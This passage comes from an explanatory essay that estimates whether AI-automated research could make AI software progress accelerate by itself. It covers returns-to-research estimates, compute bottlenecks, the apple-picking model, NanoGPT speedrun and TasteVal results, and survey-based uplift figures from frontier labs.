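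Cunningham and colleagues apply this formula to AI labs. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also assume that research effort has tripled each year, because staff at the leading labs has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Efficiency and effort grow at the same rate, so r is 1, exactly on the threshold. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, so if effort had only doubled each year, r would be 1.58. If it had quadrupled, which is two doublings, r would be 0.79.

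The formula holds only when growth is steady. If efficiency growth has been speeding up, the two effects have not yet cancelled, and the ratio is lower than the true r. Ho and Whitfill suggest that the arrival of reasoning models may have marked such a speed-up.

### From computer chips to chess

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They found that doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Even so, density had doubled roughly 21 times since then, while research effort had doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. They also found that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth, and the corresponding r is about a third.

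Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but at very different rates. With no parallel penalty, each doubling makes the next one about 15% harder if r is 5, and eight times as hard if r is a third. We can learn little about AI software from a range this wide, so Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, looked for records of software research. The table gives their single estimate for chess and 90% intervals for four other fields.

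| Field | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. *GATE* summarizes these results as a single value of about 1.25, while Davidson and colleagues use about 1 for software.

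Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, have updated it frequently since 2013, so Erdil and colleagues could trace how much less computation each version needed to play equally well. Such detailed records are unusual in software, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* For computer vision and reinforcement learning, researchers have only an average growth rate over several years. They have to start from a range of plausible values for λ and β, and the average growth rate doesn't narrow that range much.

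Even with good records, it is hard to tell how much research effort contributes to progress. Erdil and colleagues often found no measure of effort that explained progress better than assuming effort had no effect. This doesn't mean that research is useless, because when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, a simple upward trend fits the data about as well as any theory of what caused it.

The value of r also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Erdil and colleagues recommend a unit in which steady percentage growth in effort eventually produces steady percentage growth in output. Efficiency may meet this condition, but nobody knows whether intelligence does. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. They add that each gain in intelligence may greatly benefit research, which would raise r.

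### Two estimates for frontier AI

Ho and Whitfill estimate r for AI in two ways, first using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates are above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. The averages that Chan and colleagues take from this work imply an r of about 1.4. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, but they hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone, because the data cannot separate the two well.

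Ho and Whitfill's other method uses OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while algorithms across the field became about three times as efficient each year. In measuring research effort, they give compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. On that measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r comes to 0.96.

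Counting only staff would have given an r of 1.3 from the same figures. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers, which is one reason their estimates are more favourable to acceleration. If the extra compute helped researchers find better algorithms, leaving it out overstates the researchers' contribution. But staff and compute have grown together for so long that no one can tell from the record how much each contributed.

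### What counts as algorithmic progress

The numerator is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates from four works that measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) covers only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) also covers pretraining but separates small models from frontier ones, because some algorithms help only at large scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) and *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Ho, 2026) include improvements at every stage of development.

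| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho | All stages | 10 times | 2.1 |

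The 700-fold fall in the computation needed to match GPT-2 is a factor of about 2.5 a year, close to the other pretraining figures. Chan and colleagues' doubling time of four and a half months is just over sixfold a year.

The last column of the table is only a rough guide, because effort and efficiency should cover the same work over the same years. Comparing pretraining gains with the growth of a lab's entire staff makes r too low if many of the new hires work on later stages. Estimates for 2026 will also have to count AI labour as research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency grew tenfold in a year when total effort grew fivefold, r would be 1.4 instead of 2.1.

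Researchers usually calculate efficiency gains as the improvement left after accounting for extra computing power, so they count better training data as a better algorithm. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the measured improvement. Suppose efficiency and research effort both triple each year, but a third of the efficiency growth comes from data that labs buy from outside companies. Research then produces only about 1.06 doublings of efficiency a year, and r falls from 1 to 0.67.

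How much this weakens the software loop depends on whether AI can produce the data. Labs may benefit only once from filtering poor text out of a training set. But AI systems could write new problems and check the answers themselves, in which case the resulting improvement would be part of the loop.

### Research that nobody recorded

New ideas often come from outside the field that benefits from them. For example, language models commonly use residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which came largely from work on computer vision. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

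Leaving out outside research can bias the estimate of r in either direction, depending on whether the missing effort grew faster or slower than the measured effort. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the growth rate of total effort and raise r. In a field that borrows from a faster-growing neighbour, including the neighbour's research would lower r.

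The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides unusually detailed evidence on how quickly returns to research diminish. Contestants try to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut it from 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate from the code how long each improvement had taken. It concluded that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and that these figures hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

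Taken literally, this means that β was close to zero and r was very large. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of working time are weak. One contestant remembered spending 40 hours on an improvement that the language model estimated had taken about seven. The contestants said that good ideas were becoming scarcer while their tools and intuition were getting better. A team without that experience might have found that each improvement took longer.

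Earlier in the contest, a 1% improvement had cost only about $200, because most of the ideas came from elsewhere. In a separate analysis of a 31-fold speed-up, METR (2026) attributed a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and 1.6 to ideas that contestants invented. Invented ideas thus accounted for about a seventh of the doublings in speed. An invented improvement also took roughly eight times as much work as an imported one of the same size. A lab whose AI researchers were far ahead of everyone else would have few ideas left to import, so it would face the higher cost.

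### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these estimates come from human research, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse from AI.

A field that triples its staff each year probably has to accept less able or less experienced recruits. If this makes the average researcher 10% less productive each year, effort grows 2.7-fold instead of threefold, and an r of 1 becomes 1.1. AI labs could avoid this decline, since every copy of a system is as good as the original. For the economy as a whole, Ekerdt and Wu's correction for falling researcher ability nearly doubles r, but nobody has made a similar estimate for AI research.

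On the other hand, copies of one system may duplicate one another's ideas more than people do. If λ is a quarter lower for AI than for people, r is also a quarter lower, so an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. A lab could avoid part of this loss by running its AI researchers faster instead of running more, or by training each one differently so that they try different approaches.

The size of the change is another reason for caution. The data come from years in which staff roughly doubled or tripled, whereas full automation might multiply research labour a thousandfold almost at once. Jones's equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress within minutes. Ho and Whitfill describe Trammell's alternative, in which the current state of software limits the progress that extra researchers can add. This model is more realistic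 but even harder to estimate from past data.

I would expect constant quality to matter less than duplication in the first burst after automation, when the number of copies rises fastest.

### Apples within reach

Today's AI agents may also be limited to certain kinds of improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple, slowly. A robot picks faster but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

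h × e^(−p×x − q×y) + (1 − h) × e^(−p×x)

Here h is the share of apples that robots can reach, x is spending on people, y is spending on robots, and p and q are the rates at which people and robots find unpicked apples.

Suppose a tree starts with 100 apples, 40 of them within the robot's reach, and people have already picked half the apples at every height. That leaves 20 low apples and 30 high ones. The robot quickly picks the 20, and running it again achieves nothing. People then continue with the other 30, and the effort that would have halved the 50 now halves the 30. The robot's contribution is lasting, but it hasn't made the people any faster.

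The apple-picking model differs from Jones's equation, which describes the state of a technology with a single number. In Jones's equation, doubling AI labour always speeds up research by the same percentage. In the apple-picking model, doubling it speeds up research a great deal at first and then almost not at all, until a new generation of AI can reach higher apples. Progress comes in jumps, although frequent new AI models would make the overall trend look smooth.

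The jumps can still produce self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose every apple that the robot picks makes the next robot two centimetres taller. Each height gain will be larger than the last if every additional centimetre brings more than half an apple within reach, and smaller if it brings less. Acceleration therefore depends on how many useful improvements lie just beyond the current generation's ability, which can't be determined from the human record.

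METR tested how quickly agents run out of improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun contest. It gave each agent up to $10,000 for computing and a starting program that took about 86 seconds to train the model. It then estimated the budget people would have needed to achieve as much as the agent. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real improvement. Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, which people would have needed about $3,300 to match. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, equivalent to a human budget of $2,300. METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the gains from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

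These results fit the apple-picking model only in part. The newer agents kept finding improvements as their spending doubled and doubled again, so they hadn't reached a fixed ceiling. Experiments took 70% to 90% of the money in most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would have been cheaper, though it doubts the final gains would have been much larger. The starting program already contained some improvements by AI, so other agents had already found some of the easy improvements. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an agent on a similar but less thoroughly optimised program, it tried about 700 changes in two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they cut training time by about 11%.

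The Decoder points out that METR tested only older models, and that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 have come out since. Each new generation may be able to make harder discoveries, so a test of older models is weak evidence of how many discoveries newer ones can make. Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out how AI helps human researchers, and the new, easier discoveries that become possible when people make a deeper one.

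The apple-picking argument is strongest when an estimate of r from human research is applied to AI that can do only part of that research. The argument is much weaker once AI can do everything human researchers do, because AI can then find the same improvements they can. If AI can do more than human researchers, it may find improvements that none of them would have found, and the record of human research would then underestimate the returns.

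### Measurements that would narrow the range

AI companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing power they have used to train each model since 2024, which would improve estimates of how fast efficiency is growing. To measure research effort, they also ask for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and for spending on experiments and on AI researchers. Total spending would also help if the companies published a matching price index, because the price of computing falls quickly while wages don't.

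Better records still wouldn't separate the effects of algorithms from those of data. Ho and Whitfill propose controlled experiments that train models with old algorithms on new data and with new algorithms on old data, then compare the gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating how well staff and computing power can replace each other by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, and both. Labs could also randomly assign different amounts of AI labour to similar projects to measure directly how much extra copies of an AI add.

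The most useful test of the apple-picking model would be to run successive generations of AI on the same unsolved problems, starting each time from a version that no AI had improved. If the gains grew by more than the AIs' abilities did from one generation to the next, that would be evidence that many improvements remain for more capable AIs to find. The test is affordable on small problems such as NanoGPT, but an improvement that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and only a few companies can afford to check.

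## Whether more AI labour helps without more compute

Ideas for better AI software need to be tested, which usually means training a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Each round of this work requires chips as well as thought. If a lab gets ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments.

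Labs already use far more computing power for this kind of exploration than for training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, basic research, synthetic data (model-generated text used to train other models) and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same calculation for two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public.

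| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough, because the OpenAI figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one family of models whose training cost is very uncertain. But Anthropic's more recent accounts also show heavy spending on research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers.

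AI researchers also need chips to run on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research used about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July. A lab with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between running more AI researchers and more experiments.

### Two ways of writing the research equation

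How much the extra researchers help depends on how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution (θ), which earlier sections applied to different kinds of work, also measures this. If θ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate θ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the amount of compute that went into each company's models. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by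 using much more compute per employee. If θ is 2, for example, a company uses 2% more compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls by 1%.

Whitfill and Wu first assumed that research effort depends on the number of researchers and total research compute. Under this assumption, they estimated θ at 2.58, which implies that labour is a good substitute for compute.

They then replaced total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They did this because a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. If a lab gets ten times as much research compute but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train, it can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Measured this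 way, experiments became more expensive relative to pay, because models grew faster than computing prices fell. The estimate of θ was now −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The table shows what these results imply for a lab whose AI labour rises while its chips and the size of its largest model stay the same. It assumes that labour and compute matter equally at the start and leaves out the parallel penalty.

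| θ between labour and compute | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first equation) | 4.6 times | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 (second equation) | No change | No change | No change |

If θ is above 1, software can accelerate by itself as long as the returns to research (r) exceed 1, as described earlier. If θ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research input has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight, leaving one-third for labour, so r would have to exceed 3. If θ is below 1, the software loop keeps accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since progress would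 then have accelerated with a constant number of human researchers. Even so, a θ of 0.8 would allow a large temporary speed-up.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D computing as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio were constant, because they depend only on changes over time, but nobody knows whether it was. The first estimate is also less stable than the second. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, it fell from 2.58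 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

Other models assume an answer. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute to future research, so the two conditions for acceleration described earlier cover only the replacement of human labour by AI labour. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to research. In that model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and software cannot accelerate by itself.

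### Gains that appear only at large scale

The second equation is right only if small experiments are a poor guide to large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that they often are. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the newer parts of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance.

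Most of the newer parts each changed training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer used in today's language models, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Even with estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared the two designs at larger sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that switching to an early Transformer made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger runs, contributed another factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings,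 these two changes make up 88% of the gain they could account for. The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had about 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs perform at large scale, which few people have studied.

If this is right, part of the past growth in efficiency came from spending more on compute. Suppose a company trains models of the same modern design every year, each with more compute than the last, without discovering anything new. Its algorithms would appear to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but wouldn't improve at all when compared with a standard Transformer. Estimates of r that use efficiency growth at the frontier may therefore attribute to research gains that would stop if compute stopped growing.

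Small tests can also mislead researchers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used fairly small models to work out how a lab should divide a growing training budget between a larger model and more data. Their rule gave too little weight to data, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the size of the models. An AI researcher limited to small experiments could make a similar mistake, or reject a technique that helps only in large models.

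Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models but suggest another reason for it. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of it, and they had enough compute to check that these worked. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would instead look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as some academic labs do today.

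The NanoGPT speedrun in the previous section gives this argument some support, because its contestants made large gains with a small model on fixed hardware, though many of their ideas came from elsewhere. But researchers with small budgets have always had a reason to look for such improvements, and Gundlach and colleagues still put the total gain for small models below a hundredfold over eleven years. A million AI researchers might find many more improvements, but we can't infer from past gains how many are left.

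### Getting more from each experiment

Labs can also use labour to get more out of the compute they have. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less fully than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. AI agents could remove much of this waste. But even perfect use would make a final run only about three to seven times as fast, if its main stage now achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed, as Denain and Wu assume.

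Smaller experiments could save more compute. If an experiment using a thousandth of frontier compute predicts what will happen at full size, a lab can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's second equation, though, this is a one-off gain. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

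Better software can also reduce the compute an experiment needs, depending on the lab's aim. If the lab wants to run the same system with less compute, doubling training efficiency halves the compute needed for a full-sized experiment, so the lab can run twice as many. If it uses the gain to train a more capable model with the same compute, a full-sized experiment needs as much compute as before. The compute bottleneck is therefore a stronger objection to rapid growth in capability than to rapid growth in efficiency.

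A lab could also choose its experiments more carefully. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can do this as well as human experts. It uses eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, which were kept secret so that no AI system could have learned the answers. The AI system under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same one in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use a single H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts attempt the tasks with the same coding system and limits, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

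The multiplier measures skill by the compute it saves. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and an AI system needs 20, the system has a multiplier of 2, as if its chip were twice as fast. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading systems' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Another year at the recent rate would multiply them by 16.

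This result matters most if Whitfill and Wu's second equation is correct. If θ is near zero, adding more researchers of the same quality doesn't help, but better researchers still help because they learn more from each experiment.

Measured against the experts' scores, the final results in *TasteVal* doubled every 14.6 months, which was slower than the multipliers and showed no sign of acceleration. The likely reason is that experts spent many of their later hours on small improvements, so an AI system that does only slightly better overall can pass the expert's final score much earlier.

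Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more thinking can replace compute. They had an older system, Opus 5.0, keep working on its ideas while its experiments ran. It then needed about 28% less chip time to reach the same results, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no saving, and the total cost rose by 53%.

Another way to save chip time is to predict a result well enough to skip the experiment. The simplest prediction is that the next experiment will score the same as the last. Current systems have removed about half of that guess's avoidable error. If the trend continues, that share will reach 90% by about October 2030, a much slower improvement than the three-month doubling.

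The multiplier doesn't show some of the experts' advantages. The strongest of the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1, another Anthropic system, rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a newly invented component. This reflects what people or AI can do in 40 hours of chip time more than a difference between them.

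A more serious limit is that the tasks give quick, reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two systems they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The tasks also leave out the choice of which problems to work on. Because every experiment runs on one chip, the results can't show whether experiments must grow as the largest models do.

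Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless work out what would happen if the choice of experiments improved as quickly in frontier labs. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a lab with no human researchers would then probably reach self-sustaining acceleration. A lab would not reach it if a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments. Frontier labs probably spend more than 30% on experiments, so on these assumptions better choices would be enough only once almost no people were involved in the research.

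### Data as another scarce input

More researchers may not help if a lab runs out of useful data. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues found most algorithmic progress let models learn more from the same data, which suggests that further research could make up for a shortage. Millidge takes nearly the opposite view, described in the previous section, and attributes most of the measured progress to the data itself.

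Selecting better subsets of existing data seems to bring a moderate gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which the training efficiency of most older web text collections differed by at most a factor of three. The creators of one newer collection claim a factor of ten. AI researchers could do much of this selection, but they would need experiments to learn which data work best.

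AI can also write new training data, but this takes compute, and synthetic data already accounts for part of labs' R&D compute. With a fixed stock of chips, making up for a shortage of data this way leaves less compute for experiments. Data about the physical world or customers' work is harder to replace, because somebody has to take measurements or the lab has to wait for people to use its products. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of how much labs spend on data, so we can't yet calculate how easily labour or compute can replace data.

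### Varying labour and compute separately

AI labs have increased staff and compute together, so their history isn't enough to determine how well one replaces the other. No lab has published results from multiplying its research labour while keeping its compute fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI ones. A lab could divide similar projects into four groups and give one the usual resources, one ten times the AI labour, one ten times the compute, and one ten times both. If extra labour alone achieved nearly half as much as both together, θ would be well above 1, as in Whitfill and Wu's first equation. If extra labour achieved almost nothing without extra compute, θ would be close to zero.

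The lab would have to repeat the test with models of several sizes. Some runs would need to be near the size of the largest current models, since testing only small models would assume that their results carry over to large ones. If labour replaced compute equally well at every size, small experiments would be a good enough guide, and a lab could make rapid progress with the chips it has. If labour became less useful as the models grew, the second equation would be more accurate.

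## How strongly AI now speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the software loop was a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both estimates can be right, because feedback can double the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

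### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one unit of its natural logarithm), or about 4.5 points per doubling. The calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds about 4.5 points.

More efficient software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort makes software more efficient. The strength of the last link is r, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 1. The loop gain is the product of all three links:

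loop gain = r × (increase in research effort per index point) × 6.5

With r at 1, this exceeds 1 if each point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that increase directly, so Cunningham and colleagues worked it out from a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Spreading a fourfold increase over 16 points gives

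ln 4 / 16 = 1.39 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

loop gain = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

The table extends this calculation to other values of r and to an uplift of two instead of four.

| Uplift over 16 points | Increase per point | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Fourfold | 9% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.01 |

With a fourfold uplift, the loop reaches the threshold when r is about 1.78. That is near the top of the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which Chan and colleagues report as 1.2 to 1.9. The conclusion that the loop was too weak therefore holds only if the uplift was smaller than Anthropic's staff thought or r is below about 1.78.

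### Why fourfold is probably too high

Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure "very likely" an overestimate, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that respondents may interpret "uplift" differently. It favours interviewing a few employees who have thought carefully about the question over surveying an unbiased sample of the whole staff, ideally with an outside party doing the interviews.

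A fourfold uplift to people's work speeds up research by less than fourfold, because experiments also need computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so four times the labour with the same compute gives only 2.1 times the progress. Using 2.1 instead of 4 in the calculation lowers the loop gain from 0.56 to 0.31. Anthropic seems to have seen this difference itself, since its Mythos system card describes the overall uplift to its research and development as "well short of" twofold.

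The true figure might be higher, because the 9% is an average over 16 points and the later points probably mattered more. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first ten points brought an uplift of only 1.3, and the last six raised it from 1.3 to 4. Each of those six points would then have raised uplift by about 20%, and the loop gain over that stretch would have been 1.2. So the loop could have crossed the threshold by the end, even if it looks too weak on average. Nobody has published uplift figures for successive models that would show whether this happened.

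Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle link without asking anyone about uplift. If a lab spends its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much a little more AI labour would add to research. An older study of the trade-off between training and running costs implies that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no data on the spending share. If it equalled the 12% of R&D compute that Anthropic's AI-driven research used in one week of July, one point would add only 2% to 4% to research effort, and the loop gain would be between 0.12 and 0.23. A lab would have to spend at least half of its budget on running AI researchers for the loop gain to reach 1.

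This second estimate is probably too low. It assumes that labs have already adjusted their spending to what AI can do, but they were still adjusting very quickly in 2026. The study behind the 15% to 30% range also dates from 2023, before AI agents could do research.

### More code, faster tasks and more computing power

AI companies publish several other figures that seem relevant to the speed of research, and most have grown much faster than research has.

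By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer added about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. According to a securities filing Anthropic made in October, Claude's share had passed 90% by September, and output per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures count lines of code, regardless of who decided what the code should do. A researcher who used to spend one day a week typing code, and now spends none, has at most 25% more time for other work.

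Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless thinks that the growth in code implies a substantial uplift. Suppose coding used to be half of a researcher's work and is useless without the other half. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could do at most twice as much of everything, including writing code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that AI has sped up the other half too, that researchers have found ways to replace other work with code, or that much of the new code is worth little. Kwa estimates that the uplift to researchers is above two, and between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, but others at METR disagree.

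The main doubt is how much the new code is worth. METR (2026) suggests that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and that some code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code because nobody would have bothered to write it before. If an engineer now writes eight lines for every old one, and seven of the eight are worth a tenth as much as normal code, the total value has risen by a factor of 1.7. Researchers may also write code because they enjoy working with AI, even if it contributes nothing to their research.

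Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic relied on its own models to rate the work. This share is a better measure of research progress than lines of code, but it can still overstate AI's contribution. If people did as much as before, and AI added 35 small tasks for every 100 of theirs, the AI share would be 26% even if the additional tasks achieved almost nothing. The share can also understate AI's contribution, since a supervisor who spends an hour directing a month's worth of experiments may have contributed very little to them.

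OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used to run its coding models rose a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. The rise is good evidence that OpenAI found these models much more useful than before, because it could have used the same chips for experiments. It does not show how much faster the research went. A company that expects better models soon might also use a lot of compute to learn how to work with them.

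METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about the value and speed of their work. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in 2027. METR thinks value is a closer measure of a person's contribution to AI progress, and that speed tends to exaggerate it. For example, someone might use AI to make a chart in an hour that would have taken a day by hand, but they would never have spent a day on it. Value is harder to judge than speed, though, and METR doesn't consider its checks for consistent answers conclusive.

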